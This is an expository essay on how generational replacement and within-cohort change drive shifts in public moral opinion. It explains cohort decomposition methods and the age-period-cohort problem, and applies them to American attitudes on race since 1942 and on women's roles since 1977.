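# Generational Replacement and Changed Minds as Causes of Moral Change

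## How generations and changed minds both move public opinion

Moral change, as social scientists study it, is a shift over time in what the members of a society think is right and wrong, such as whether a restaurant may refuse black customers, whether a married woman should have a career, or whether two men may marry. Average opinion on such questions can move because people change their minds. It can also move even if nobody does, because people with older views die and people with newer views reach adulthood. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a birth cohort being the group of people born in the same year or span of years. Within-cohort change is change over time in the average view of people in the same birth cohort, whatever its cause.

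Two imaginary towns each have 100 adults, 30 of whom think that women should be able to hold public office. Over twenty years, 20 opponents in the first town change their minds, and nobody dies, comes of age or moves. In the second town no adult ever changes their mind, but 20 opponents die and 20 young supporters come of age. Support rises from 30% to 50% in both towns, so polls taken only at the start and end would show identical trends. Better arguments might have brought the change sooner in the first town, but no argument put to an adult could have made any difference in the second, where support rises only as young supporters replace opponents who die.

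Real countries lie somewhere between these towns. Where they lie matters for how fast a society could correct a moral mistake, and for what would happen to moral change if people lived for centuries or if AI systems did decades of moral argument in a few years. But a finding that cohorts changed their views does not show whether anyone was open to argument. Individual persuasion is a lasting change in one person's view caused by arguments, evidence, stories or contact with other people. It is one of several possible causes of within-cohort change.

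### Mannheim and Ryder

Most later work on generations starts from *The Problem of Generations* (Mannheim, 1952), an essay by Karl Mannheim, a Hungarian-born sociologist who taught in Frankfurt and London. The essay, first published in German in 1927–28, begins with two older thought experiments. David Hume imagined human generations succeeding one another as butterflies do, with the old all vanishing at once and the new all arriving at once. Each generation could then choose its own form of government, and Hume concluded that political continuity is necessary only because people are continuously dying and being born. Auguste Comte imagined changing the length of life. He thought longer lives would slow progress, because the old would act as a brake for longer, and lives half as long would speed it up, though he feared that too fast a pace would lead to shallowness.

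Mannheim thought this tradition too neat, partly because it assumed that parents are always a conservative force. He imagined a society in which one generation lives for ever and none follows. Such a society would above all lack "fresh contact", the meeting of a new person with a culture that others have built up. Adults experience something similar when they emigrate or move from a village to a city, and it can change them strikingly, but they are adjusting minds that are already formed. Members of a new generation meet the culture for the first time and can take up parts of it and leave others. Without them, Mannheim argued, any basic attitude would probably persist once people had adopted it. He granted that persistence has advantages but worried that it would make people one-sided, unless their minds were so elastic that they could start again at any time. He also saw a use for death,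 because it lets a society forget, which people who lived for ever would have to learn to do by some other means.

The argument depends on Mannheim's claim that early impressions form a "natural view of the world", which gives later experiences their meaning. He held that this view still guides even a person who spends a lifetime rejecting it. He estimated that real questioning starts at about 17. To judge the age at which the foundations are laid, he used language as an outward sign, citing the linguist Meillet's view that a person's speech and dialect do not change after 25. He also held that an adult who moves to a new country adapts deliberately and only in part, while a child adapts without noticing. Mannheim based all of this on analogy and common observation, and offered no counts of people's opinions.

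Mannheim also qualified his argument in ways that later summaries tend to drop. He said that young people are not progressive by nature, and pointed to the German student associations of his time, which were less progressive than many old liberals. He thought young people bring a readiness to re-orient whatever movement they join. He also observed that people born at the same time do not all think alike. In Germany after 1800, one group of young people grew more conservative and romantic while another grew liberal and rationalist in response to the same events. He added that old people become more receptive to the young when society changes quickly, and may even be more receptive than the middle-aged, who cannot yet give up the approach they started with.

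Researchers now use the idea in the form that the demographer Norman Ryder gave it. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, a paper first published in 1965, argued that a society outlasts its members because new cohorts arrive every year. These cohorts may threaten its stability, but they also give it an opportunity to transform itself. They come to differ through their schooling, their peers and the history they live through. Ryder called this turnover of people "demographic metabolism" and thought that it makes up for the limited flexibility of individuals. He compared a society of immortals to a "stagnant pond", but added that metabolism makes change possible without guaranteeing that the change is for the better. Lutz (2012), in *Demographic Metabolism*, quotes the paper's key phrases and tries to turn the idea into a forecasting method.

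Fosse and Winship, in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* (2023), describe Ryder's central insight as the idea that a population can change without any individual in it changing. They distinguish changes *of* individuals, where one person replaces another, from changes *in* individuals. Ryder believed that people change most when they are young and that these changes level off after early adulthood, which is a more testable form of Mannheim's view.

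Generational replacement depends on two assumptions, which Stockard, Gray and colleagues name in *Race Differences in Cohort Effects on Non-Marital Fertility in the United States*. The "life stage principle" holds that an event affects people differently depending on their age when they experience it. The "lasting effects principle" holds that the resulting differences endure. If young people had distinctive opinions at 20 but drifted back to their parents' opinions by 40, each new cohort's effect would fade and leave the average where it was.

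Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, sets out two rival models of how culture changes. In the settled dispositions model, adults keep the views they formed early and depart from them only briefly, so lasting change has to come through demographic replacement. The physicist Max Planck famously made a similar claim about scientists, that a new theory wins when its opponents die. In the active updating model, adults respond to the climate around them, and the revised view becomes their new starting point. Researchers have tested both models against surveys that interview the same adults repeatedly. Lutz borrowed Ryder's vocabulary but argued that a society of immortals need not stagnate if people go on learning and changing throughout life. He treated how far cohorts keep their characteristics as an empirical question, with a different answer for each characteristic. A person's highest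 level of schooling hardly changes after early adulthood, while a sense of being European as well as French or Austrian is much less fixed.

### Splitting a trend into two parts

Researchers use a decomposition to split a total change in opinion into a part due to generational replacement and a part due to change within cohorts. They usually work from repeated cross-sections, surveys in which interviewers ask a new sample the same questions each time. Most of the American work uses the General Social Survey (GSS), which has covered the attitudes of US adults since 1972. Because each sample is new, researchers cannot tell whether any particular person changed, but they can follow a cohort by comparing, for example, people born in the 1940s and interviewed in 1975 with people born in the 1940s and interviewed in 1995.

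Researchers made such calculations before there was a standard method. In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, Davis compared answers to a 1954 survey on tolerance of Communists and atheists with answers to the same questions in 1972–73. Tolerant answers had risen by about 23% on average. He attributed about 5% to cohort replacement itself and about 4% to the better schooling of later cohorts, leaving most of the increase to other causes.

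The recipe that became common is the linear decomposition that the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh published in 1989. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, explain it as they apply it. Start with every respondent from every year of the survey, and record for each one the answer, the survey year and the year of birth. Then fit a straight-line equation to all of them at once:

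support = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The number *a* is a constant that sets the general level. The number *b* is the difference that one more calendar year makes among people with the same year of birth, and *c* is the difference that one later year of birth makes among people interviewed in the same year. If support is in percentage points, so are *b* and *c*. The two parts follow:

within-cohort part = b × years elapsed

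replacement part = c × rise in the average birth year

These should add up to the whole change. Averaging the equation over everybody interviewed in the first year gives average support in that year, with the average birth year in place of each person's own. The same can be done for the last year. Subtracting the first average from the last removes the constant and leaves *b* times the years between the surveys plus *c* times the change in the average birth year.

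In an invented case, support for some reform rises from 30% in 1980 to 50% in 2000. Over the same period, the average birth year of the adults surveyed rises by 16 years, from 1935 to 1951. The fitted equation gives *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5. The within-cohort part is 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, and the replacement part is 0.5 × 16 = 8 points, which add up to the 20-point rise.

Support among people born in 1935 rose from 30% in 1980 to 42% in 2000, a gain of 12 points from changed minds. The average adult in 1980 was born in 1935, but by 2000 the average adult was born in 1951. People born in 1951 were 8 points more supportive than people born in 1935, which brought average support to 50%. The average birth year rose by only 16 years in those 20 because the average age rose from 45 to 49. If the average age had stayed the same, the average birth year would have risen by 20 years and replacement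 would have added 10 points. An ageing population therefore slows replacement even when cohorts differ by just as much.

Kranjac and Wagmiller used the GSS question on sexual relations between two adults of the same sex, and counted only the answer "not wrong at all" as acceptance. Between 1973 and 1991 acceptance rose by just 3.5 points. Their decomposition gave a replacement part of +4.8, because more accepting cohorts were replacing less accepting ones, and a within-cohort part of −4.6, because the cohorts already in the survey were becoming less accepting. This is perhaps the best argument for the method, since the overall figures don't show these opposing changes.

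In this case, the two parts sum to 0.2 points, far short of the recorded rise of 3.5. The line is fitted to all the answers and need not pass through the values for the first and last years, which carry some sampling error and may sit off the trend. When the parts and the total differ greatly, a straight line describes the change poorly or the end years were unusual. The coefficients are also averages over the period the researcher picks. Kranjac and Wagmiller noted a criticism that results depend on the length of the period, so they ran the calculation separately on shorter stretches of years, though they concede that any choice of cut points is arbitrary.

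### Why age, period and cohort cannot be fully separated

Three sorts of influence lie behind the two numbers. Age effects are differences due to growing older. Period effects are differences due to events that touch everyone at one time, such as a war or a court ruling. Cohort effects are differences due to when a person was born. It would be natural to hope that a large enough survey could measure all three. It cannot, for a reason that has nothing to do with sample size:

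age = survey year − birth year

Any two of a person's age, birth year and the survey year determine the third. As Vaisey puts it, there are only two "real" variables from which to estimate three effects. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, a review of the methods, finds little agreement on a solution after hundreds if not thousands of articles.

A little algebra shows what happens to *b* and *c*. Suppose that each year of age adds *A* points of support, each calendar year adds *P* points and each later year of birth adds *C* points. Then

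support = constant + A × age + P × survey year + C × birth year

Put survey year minus birth year in place of age, and collect the terms:

support = constant + (P + A) × survey year + (C − A) × birth year

So *b* equals *P* + *A*, the period effect plus the ageing effect, and *c* equals *C* − *A*, the cohort effect minus the ageing effect. The survey determines *b* and *c*, but not the three separate effects. For any ageing effect, there is a period effect and a cohort effect that give the same *b* and *c*.

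The invented example, with *b* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, fits all of the following scenarios. Over the twenty years, average age rises by 4 years and average birth year by 16.

| World | A, per year of age | P, per calendar year | C, per year of birth | What produced the 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing makes no difference | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 from period, 8 from cohort |
| People turn against the reform as they age | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 22 from period, −2 from ageing |
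| People warm to the reform as they age | 0.6 | 0 | 1.1 | 17.6 from cohort, 2.4 from ageing |

In the middle row there are no generations in Mannheim's sense. People born in 1951 are more supportive than people born in 1935 only because they are younger, and they will lose that extra support as they get older. In the bottom row, support among people who were already adults rose only because they were getting older, not because of any event, argument or change of mood, and nearly all of the rest of the trend is generational. A researcher who decomposes the trend in any of these worlds gets the same 12 and 8.

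This is why Kranjac and Wagmiller warn that their replacement part combines cohort with age and their within-cohort part combines period with age. The warning applies to their own result for 1973–1991, where they describe the −4.6 as cohorts becoming less accepting as time passed and their members aged. Ageing may well be the explanation, but a shift toward hostility among people of every age would have produced the same figure.

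Choosing among such worlds requires information from outside the survey. If there is good reason to think that growing older has little effect on a particular opinion, *A* can be taken as near zero, and the two parts mean roughly what their names suggest. Anyone who reads the replacement part as the effect of generations is making this assumption, which is more believable for some questions than for others. Following the same people over time does not solve the problem, because they also grow one year older with every calendar year.

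Ryder thought the search for three separate effects was a waste of time, "a question without an answer". Like him, Fosse and Winship don't try to separate the effects. They describe how each cohort changes as it ages and how successive cohorts compare at the same age, without assigning causes. In the invented example, the difference between successive cohorts at the same age is the sum of *b* and *c*: in every row of the table, people born a year later are 1.1 points more supportive at any given age. Applying this approach to GSS data on the strength of Americans' attachment to a political party shows that attachment rose as cohorts aged, while each new cohort was less attached than the one before. Neither trend was easy to see in a plain graph of the averages.

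### How fast replacement can go

Replacement has a speed limit, and it takes very little to derive. Suppose that nobody changes an opinion. In the course of a year some adults die and an equal number of young people come of age. The only way for support to rise is for the people entering to be more supportive than the people leaving, so

yearly change = yearly turnover × (support among those entering − support among those leaving)

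If 20 of a town's 1,000 adults die in a year while 20 people turn 18, turnover is 2%. If 20% of those who die supported the reform (4 people) and 60% of those who turn 18 support it (12 people), replacement adds 8 supporters, or 0.8 percentage points. These inputs are illustrative. A turnover of 2% corresponds to adult lives of about 50 years in a population of constant size, and a 40-point gap between the youngest and the oldest would be large for most moral questions.

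At that rate a 20-point rise takes 25 years. The invented reform in the last example gained 20 points in 20 years, so with these inputs something besides replacement must have contributed, and no regression is needed to show it. Even if every young person favoured a reform and every dying person opposed it, the gap would be 100 points and replacement would add only 2 points a year. Faster change has to come from existing adults changing their minds, or from unusual turnover, as in a war, an epidemic or a wave of migration. Kranjac and Wagmiller likewise describe change that comes mainly through replacement as gradual and concentrated in the newest cohorts, whereas within-cohort change can transform opinion over a short period and across a much broader part of the population.

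The gap between new adults and the people dying eventually closes unless each new cohort differs from the one before. If everyone starts at 20% support and each new cohort arrives at 60% and stays there, the average rises for 50 years, until the first supportive cohorts begin to die, and then stays at 60%. The formula also partly supports Comte's guess that longer lives would slow change. Doubling the length of adult life halves turnover, which halves the yearly change for any given gap. The gap itself might widen, though, because the people dying would have formed their views twice as long ago.

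### What a decomposition cannot show

The within-cohort part of a trend shows how much the average answer among people born in given years differs between two dates. Many things can cause that difference, so it is not necessarily the share of moral change that came from people changing their minds, though some of the terms used for it suggest that it is. *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, a GSS report that splits the trends in 42 questions asked between 1972 and 1989, calls the within-cohort part "conversion". Kranjac and Wagmiller describe theirs as "individual change".

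Some of these causes do change minds, though not always by argument. A law may alter what people regard as normal. Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest that the legalisation of same-sex marriage marked a new norm that stigmatised anti-gay beliefs. They list a reframed public debate and more contact with openly gay people as other possible causes, but say they cannot separate these causes in their analysis. A reframed debate and personal contact come close to persuasion as defined above. Stigma, however, may lead one person to drop an opinion and another to keep it but give the interviewer a more acceptable answer, and both give the same survey answer. Ageing is also part of *b*, as the algebra above showed.

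Opinion within a cohort can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because the cohort's membership changes. Migration brings in new members, and death may remove supporters and opponents at different rates. Suppose 40 of a cohort's 100 members support a reform, and over some years 15 opponents and 5 supporters die. Support rises from 40% to about 44%, or 35 of the remaining 80. Ryder wrote that a cohort's composition alters through selective changes in its membership as well as through changes in its members.

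Adults can change their minds even when the within-cohort part of the change in opinion is zero. If 15 members of a cohort come to favour a reform while 15 others turn against it, the cohort's average stays the same. To detect these changes, researchers need a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions several times.

The replacement part can include change produced by argument, because some persuasion happens before people are old enough to be surveyed. The GSS interviews adults from the age of 18, so if a teacher, a book or a campaign wins over a class of 15-year-olds, the effect appears in the replacement part once they are old enough to be interviewed, and adds nothing to the within-cohort part. A trend could therefore be entirely replacement and still involve a great deal of successful persuasion, provided that all of it happened to people under 18. Davis's figures hint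 at this, since almost half of the change he traced to cohorts came through their better schooling. His calculation does not show whether schooling made people tolerant by giving them reasons or by some other means, such as the company they kept there.

The two parts are also less independent than they look in the arithmetic. Mannheim observed that pupils educate their teachers as well as the reverse, and he thought that new impulses begin with the young and are then "reflected back" on their elders. If he was right, some within-cohort change among the old happens because the young are there, but in a decomposition all of it is counted as within-cohort change. We therefore can't conclude from the 12 points of within-cohort change in the invented example that a society without any new generations would still have moved by 12.

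## American attitudes on race since the 1940s

The National Opinion Research Center (NORC), which now runs the GSS, carried out the first national survey of white Americans' attitudes toward black Americans in 1942, thirty years before the GSS began. One of the survey's questions stayed in use for more than half a century, which makes race a good first test of how much moral change depends on younger generations replacing older ones.

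### Schools, neighbourhoods and marriage

NORC's interviewers asked whether white and black students should go to the same schools or to separate schools. Among white respondents, 30% chose the same schools in 1942, 49% in 1956, 63% in 1963, 74% in 1970 and 90% in 1984 (Smith and Sheatsley 1984, *American Attitudes toward Race Relations*). By 1995 the figure had reached 96% (Bobo 2001, *Racial Attitudes and Relations at the Close of the Twentieth Century*). Bobo also reports that in the early 1940s 54% of white Americans wanted segregated public transport, and 54% thought that white people should come first for jobs. By the early 1970s hardly anyone defended either view, and pollsters stopped asking about them in national surveys.

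Attitudes to interracial marriage changed later. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining state bans in 1967, but in the late 1980s about a quarter of adults in the GSS still supported laws against marriages between black and white people, according to *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*. Bobo puts the figure for white Americans at one in five in 1990. By 2002 it was 12%, as Downey reports in *You Would Choose Now*, an analysis of GSS answers up to 2024. The share of GSS respondents who agreed that white people have a right to keep black people out of their neighbourhoods fell from more than 40% in 1973 to less than 10% in 2002.

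The GSS then dropped both questions. Downey says that a question becomes less useful once nearly everyone gives the same answer. In 2010, fewer than 4% of respondents said they would not vote for a qualified black presidential candidate from their own party. If 1% of respondents were counted in that group only because they misheard the question or had their answer recorded wrongly, they would make up about a quarter of it. Old questions can also annoy people or make them wonder about the views of whoever wrote the survey.

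### How much of the decline came from replacement

Support for integrated schools rose by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year on average between 1942 and 1984. Generational replacement could produce a rise of that size if almost every new adult favoured integration. But Smith and Sheatsley calculate that support for integrated schools, neighbourhoods and transport grew by 1.1 points a year from 1942 to 1956, and by 2.1 points a year from 1956 to 1963, the years of bus boycotts and lunch-counter sit-ins. At a turnover of 2% a year, replacement can add at most 2 points a year, and the actual difference between young and old was much smaller than that maximum requires, so many adults must have changed their answers.

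The evidence that people changed their minds is even clearer for the South. Smith and Sheatsley use a scale from 0 to 5 that counts tolerant answers to five questions, on schools, neighbourhoods, dining, marriage laws and whether black people should "push themselves" where they are not wanted. The average for white southerners rose by 0.70, from 1.47 in 1970 to 2.17 in 1972. About 4% of adults would have been replaced in that time. Even if all of the dead had scored 0 and all of the newcomers had scored 5, the average would have risen by only 0.2.

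Average scores rose by similar amounts among white southerners of different ages, with gains of 0.91 points for those under 25, 0.84 for those aged 25 to 44, and 0.73 for those aged 45 to 64. The rise varied more by place and education. It was about one point in southern metropolitan areas outside the largest cities, but 0.17 in rural areas. It was 0.76 among people whose education ended with high school, but 0.27 among those who had only been to grade school. Each group is a small part of a national sample, so the exact figures are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a rise this large across so many groups. Courts were forcing southern school districts to desegregate in these years. That may have persuaded people or only taught them that the matter was settled, and the survey answers would look the same in either case.

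Attitudes changed more slowly after 1972, and this kind of arithmetic can no longer settle the cause. Between 1977 and 1984 the national average on the scale rose by 0.06 a year, which replacement could have produced if the gap between new and dying adults had been extreme. Separating the two causes therefore requires a decomposition. Glenn Firebaugh and Kenneth Davis made one in *Trends in Antiblack Prejudice, 1972–1984* (1988), a year before Firebaugh set out the general method. They concluded that prejudice declined both because individuals became less prejudiced and because less prejudiced cohorts replaced more prejudiced ones. They also compared regions, because the South had started so far behind. On Smith and Sheatsley's scale, the gap between white people in the North and the South fell from 1.34 points in 1963 to 0.68 in 1984.

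James Davis's *Changeable Weather* supports the within-cohort half of this result. Davis found that answers on crime and welfare became more conservative within cohorts for part of the 1970s and 1980s, while answers on race became more liberal throughout, including those on two enforcement questions about busing children between school districts and laws against discrimination in house sales. The exception was support for spending to improve the conditions of black Americans, which fell within cohorts in the late 1970s, as did support for most kinds of public spending.

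### Young white adults in the 1980s

During the 1980s many Americans believed that racism was growing among young white people. Such a trend would have weakened or even reversed the effect of replacement. Steeh and Schuman (1992), in *Young white adults*, tested this belief with 12 questions on racial policy from the GSS and the National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. They compared white adults who had come of age at different times since 1959, and found no sign that those who came of age in the 1980s were less tolerant. They also found no consistent decline in racial liberalism among white adults overall from 1984 to 1990.

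Steeh and Schuman had to assume that ageing has a negligible effect on these attitudes. If people become less tolerant as they age, the youth of the newest adults could hide a real decline in tolerance from one cohort to the next. Some evidence supports the assumption. *Changeable Weather* found that cohorts' answers on race became more liberal as their members aged, and Danigelis and colleagues (2007) found that Americans over 60 also changed, mostly toward greater tolerance. Ageing could still have a conservative effect that events outweighed, but the answers can be explained without assuming this.

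A finding that young adults were no less tolerant than earlier cohorts does not show that they were more tolerant, and replacement eventually stops changing attitudes once new cohorts stop differing from one another. Something like this happened on housing, where Downey finds big differences in support for a right to discriminate when selling a house between people born in 1900 and people born in 1960, but hardly any among later cohorts. Support for that right still fell from about 65% in 1973 to below 20% in 2024, and the later decline came increasingly from adults changing their answers. On segregated neighbourhoods and interracial marriage, by contrast, each new cohort continued to be less likely than the last to give the racist answer.

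### The shift after 2012

Until about 2012 researchers could describe the change in white attitudes as slow and generational. Morgan (2022), in *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities*, tested whether that description still held by building three scales from GSS interviews with white adults from 2006 to 2020. The first measures prejudice and bigotry, with questions such as whether black people are lazier than white people or whether the respondent would oppose a close relative marrying a black person. The second measures opposition to what Morgan calls compensatory interventions, such as preferential hiring or a special government duty to raise black living standards. The third is a version of political scientists' racial resentment scale, which combines the two kinds of question. Its questions include whether discrimination explains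 black Americans' worse jobs and housing and whether they should work their way up "without special favors".

Morgan fitted a model to the answers from 2006 to 2012, using each person's birth cohort, education, social class and gender. He then used it to project how white opinion would have moved if nothing had changed except the make-up of the population. He treated any change the projection could not account for as a period effect. The table gives the change from 2012 to 2018 in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary.

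| Scale | Total change | Change beyond replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to compensatory interventions | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| Racial resentment | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| Prejudice and bigotry | −0.23 | −0.18 |

Opposition to compensatory interventions changed the most, and generational replacement explains about a twentieth of its decline. Replacement explains about a fifth of the change in prejudice and bigotry, which changed the least.

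A rough calculation supports the same conclusion without Morgan's model. At a turnover of 2% a year, about 12% of adults are replaced in six years. To move the average by 0.40 standard deviations, the newcomers would have had to differ from the people who died by more than three standard deviations, which would mean that almost every young adult was more favourable than almost every old one. Ageing is no better an explanation, because white adults were also growing older between 2006 and 2012, when opposition to these policies hardly changed.

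In 2020 the GSS re-interviewed people from its 2016 and 2018 surveys. Racial resentment and opposition to compensatory interventions had fallen a little further, while the decline in prejudice may have levelled off. Because these were the same people, Morgan could also estimate change within individuals alone, and this estimate agreed with his main results. A panel that the political scientists Hopkins and Washington ran in 13 waves between 2008 and 2018 provides independent support. They used it to test whether Donald Trump's explicit remarks about minorities had made it more acceptable for white Americans to express prejudice. On most of their measures, expressed prejudice against black and Hispanic people fell after the 2016 campaign, according to their abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2019), *With the rise of Trump, the fall of racial prejudice?*

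Morgan thinks the likely cause was the movement for racial justice, especially after the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. The timing fits, but he says he has no direct evidence. After removing the effect of replacement, he found that opposition to compensatory interventions fell by about 0.11 standard deviations a year among Democrats and by 0.03 among Republicans. Some of that difference could come from people changing party. If prejudiced Democrats became Republicans, the average Democrat would look more sympathetic even if nobody's racial attitudes had changed. Party switching cannot explain the change among white adults as a whole, however, because it only moves people between groups.

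### The newest readings

Morgan took a first look at the 2021 GSS, and the changes seemed to have persisted. He left that survey out of his analysis because the pandemic had forced the GSS to move many interviews online, which changed who took part and how they answered.

Downey's analysis of data up to 2024 gives mixed evidence on whether the shift has lasted. Support for open housing laws has kept rising, and opposition to preferential hiring has fallen over the long run, though it remains high. But the share of people who say that black Americans' worse jobs, income and housing are "mainly due to discrimination", a belief included in the racial resentment scale on which Morgan recorded a large fall, is lower in the latest data than a few years earlier. The youngest respondents also seem somewhat more likely than earlier cohorts to believe in innate differences in ability. For questions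 that the GSS has dropped, Downey uses Gallup polls, which found 4% opposed to interracial marriage in 2021 and about 3% unwilling to vote for a black candidate in 2019. Old-fashioned prejudice on those two matters had evidently not returned by then.

The apparent reversal is uncertain for two reasons. Downey does not single out white respondents, so his figures and Morgan's describe different populations. People may also be franker on a web form than with an interviewer in person, so part of any fall in sympathy after 2020 may come from the change of method. Still, a partial retreat would not be surprising if events drove the rise. Gallup has asked since 1948 what Americans consider the country's most important problem. In 1967, a year of urban riots, 52% named racism or a related problem. The figure reached peaks of 18% during 2015–2017 and 19% in 2020–2021, after the killing of George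 Floyd. Downey observes that these peaks follow events and news coverage more than the number of people with racist views. Beliefs about how much discrimination exists may rise and fall with attention to the issue, unlike beliefs about whether schools should be segregated.

### Principles, policies and acceptable answers

White Americans' answers in the same years varied widely with the question. In 1982–84, 89% of white respondents rejected separate schools, but in 1983 only 23% favoured busing children to integrate them. Also in 1983, 6% objected to sending their child to a school with a few black pupils, 26% to one that was half black, and 62% to one that was mostly black. Bobo describes a general pattern in which support for equality is greatest in public and impersonal settings, such as transport and jobs, and falls as the setting becomes more private. Answers about marriage fit this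 pattern. In 2014–2018, 16.5% of white adults told the GSS that they would oppose a close relative marrying a black person, several times the share of Americans who tell Gallup that they oppose interracial marriage in general.

Researchers disagree about the reasons for white opposition to policies such as busing or preferential hiring. Smith and Sheatsley thought that most white people were applying the principle of equal treatment, which they had come to accept and which preferences seem to violate. They pointed out that in 1984, 32% of white respondents wanted to increase spending on the conditions of black Americans, while 19% wanted to cut it. Bobo contrasts two later positions, both from 1997. David Sears and colleagues argued that racial animus explains much of the white opposition to such policies, while Paul Sniderman and Edward Carmines argued, from experiments embedded in surveys,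 that prejudice is not a main source of opposition to affirmative action.

About 84% of white adults in 2014–2018 opposed preferential hiring. If that opposition expresses racism, most of the moral change since 1942 was shallow, but if it expresses a view about the role of government, the change was deep and the remaining dispute is about something else. Morgan takes a position in between, concluding that more than 30% of white adults are willing to express some attitude that can reasonably be called racist. The shift after 2014 was faster than would be expected if opposition rested wholly on settled principles about government, or if it rested on deep animus.

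All of these figures also depend on what people will say to a stranger. Morgan notes that most opinion researchers think face-to-face interviews understate prejudice, because respondents know which answers are respectable. A constant understatement would affect the level of prejudice recorded but not the trend. However, the pressure to give respectable answers has surely changed over these eighty years, since the majority supported segregated schools in 1942. Some of the recorded decline must therefore be a decline in willingness to express prejudice, which is a real change in social norms but not a result of persuasion.

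Several findings suggest that people hiding their views does not fully explain the decline in expressed prejudice. Downey points out that marriages between black and white Americans have become more common as opposition to them has fallen, and that Barack Obama could not have won close elections if large numbers of voters had been hiding a refusal to vote for a black candidate. If Trump's campaign had loosened the norm against open prejudice, people who had been hiding their views should have become more willing to express them, yet expressed prejudice fell in the Hopkins and Washington panel. However, this may be because Trump's opponents became keener to distance themselves from him. Morgan raises a similar worry about the answers on compensatory policies, since some white adults may have come to feel that they were expected to support the movement for racial justice. He also worries that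 prejudiced people may have become more likely than others to refuse interviews, in which case the surveys would show a decline in prejudice that did not happen.

### Whether replacement will end the conflict

The political scientists Christopher DeSante and Candis Watts Smith reject the conclusion many commentators have drawn from the long series, that racism will disappear as tolerant generations take over. In *Less is More* (2020) they object that polling organisations rely on outdated questions about stereotypes and social distance, to which respondents know the acceptable answer. Their book *Racial Stasis*, also published in 2020, uses four statements instead, and *New thinking about generational change about race* summarises what they found when they put these to white respondents in a 2016 national survey.

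About 14% of white millennials (born from 1981 onward) agreed that they feared people of other races, the same share as among older white adults. About 20% of the millennials and 21% of the older adults thought that racial problems in the US are rare. The groups differed more on the other statements: 59% of millennials and 43% of older adults agreed that white people have advantages because of their skin colour, and 85% of millennials and 77% of older adults said they were angry that racism exists. DeSante and Smith consider these differences small. They stress that nearly one in five white millennials was angry about racism but denied that white people have advantages. They call such people "walking contradictions" and say their policy preferences help to sustain racial inequality.

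The two answers are not strictly contradictory, since someone may be angry that racists exist while believing that racists no longer do much to hold black Americans back. That belief may be wrong, but it can be sincere, and because it is about facts, evidence might correct it. Calling a 16-point gap small is also a stretch. The argument about speed is stronger. With that gap and a turnover of 2% a year, replacement raises the share who recognise white advantages by about 0.3 points a year, or 3 points in a decade. It has no effect on fear of other races, where there is no gap.

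In *The Racial Views of White Americans* (Scholars Strategy Network), DeSante and Smith report no observable change in white racial resentment in election surveys from the mid-1980s to 2014. *Symbolic Racism 1986-2000* (2005), a Virginia Tech thesis that decomposed a closely related measure, found a slight increase. If 2% of adults are replaced each year, more than half are replaced in 28 years. The average could have stayed the same only if new adults were about as resentful as the people they replaced, or if they were less resentful but cohorts became more resentful over time, offsetting the difference.

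The prediction of stasis did worse. It relied on a series that stops in 2014, and in Morgan's data most of the fall in racial resentment comes after that year. His model attributes about 0.03 standard deviations of the fall between 2012 and 2018 to generational replacement and 0.29 to change beyond replacement. At that pace, replacement would have needed more than fifty years to produce as large a fall as changes among adults produced in six. The same shift widened the gap between the parties, since Democrats moved much further than Republicans, and racial resentment became a better predictor of how white Americans vote.

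## Attitudes to women's roles, and why the change slowed

White Americans' answers about the principle of racial equality moved in one direction for most of eighty years. But Americans' views of women's roles became more egalitarian for two decades, then less so for several years, and then recovered. This reversal makes views of women's roles a better test of what generational replacement can and cannot explain.

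### Four questions since 1977

The GSS first asked four questions about women's roles in 1977 and has asked them in every survey since 1985. The table gives the percentage of adults who chose the egalitarian answer to each. The figures come from a 2014 briefing by the sociologists David Cotter, Joan Hermsen and Reeve Vanneman for the Council on Contemporary Families, a group of family researchers. In the first three rows, the 1977 figure is 100% minus the percentage who gave the traditional answer, so it may include a few people with no opinion.

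| Egalitarian answer | 1977 | 1993–94 | Low point | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees that it is better if the man achieves outside the home and the woman looks after home and family | 34 | 63 | 58 (2000) | 68 |
| Disagrees that a preschool child is likely to suffer if the mother works | 32 | 57 | 51 (2000) | 65 |
| Agrees that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home | 48 | 69 | 60 (2000) | 72 |
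| Thinks that men and women are equally suited to politics | 48 | 75 | 69 (2004) | 76 |

The average respondent gave 1.5 egalitarian answers out of four in 1977, 2.6 in 1994 and 2.8 in 2012. In a later brief with data to 2016, Cotter reports that the share of egalitarian answers to each of the four questions had risen above its mid-1990s peak.

Three of the questions are about mothers and paid work, so they cover only part of what people believe about women. *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men, lists several others that the GSS dropped because so few people still gave the traditional answer. By 1998, only 15% agreed that women should leave running the country to men, and by 2010, 96% said they would vote for a qualified woman nominated for president by their party.

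### How much of the rise came from replacement

In 1988 the sociologists Mason and Lu compared GSS answers from 1977 and 1985 on women's roles as wives and mothers. They found that support for egalitarian roles had risen significantly among both men and women, although commentators had speculated about a backlash against feminism in those years. More of the rise came from change within cohorts than from cohort replacement. The rise was about the same size in every social group except women with college degrees, whose support was already high in 1977.

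Firebaugh, who devised the linear decomposition, adapted existing methods in 1992 to split the change in attitudes between 1972 and 1988 into cohort replacement and change within cohorts. Both were substantial, but replacement contributed steadily while change within cohorts was erratic from one survey to the next. This is partly because roughly the same share of adults dies every year, whatever is in the news, and the gap between the views of newcomers and those of the dying changes slowly. Opinion within a cohort can jump, stall or reverse in a short time.

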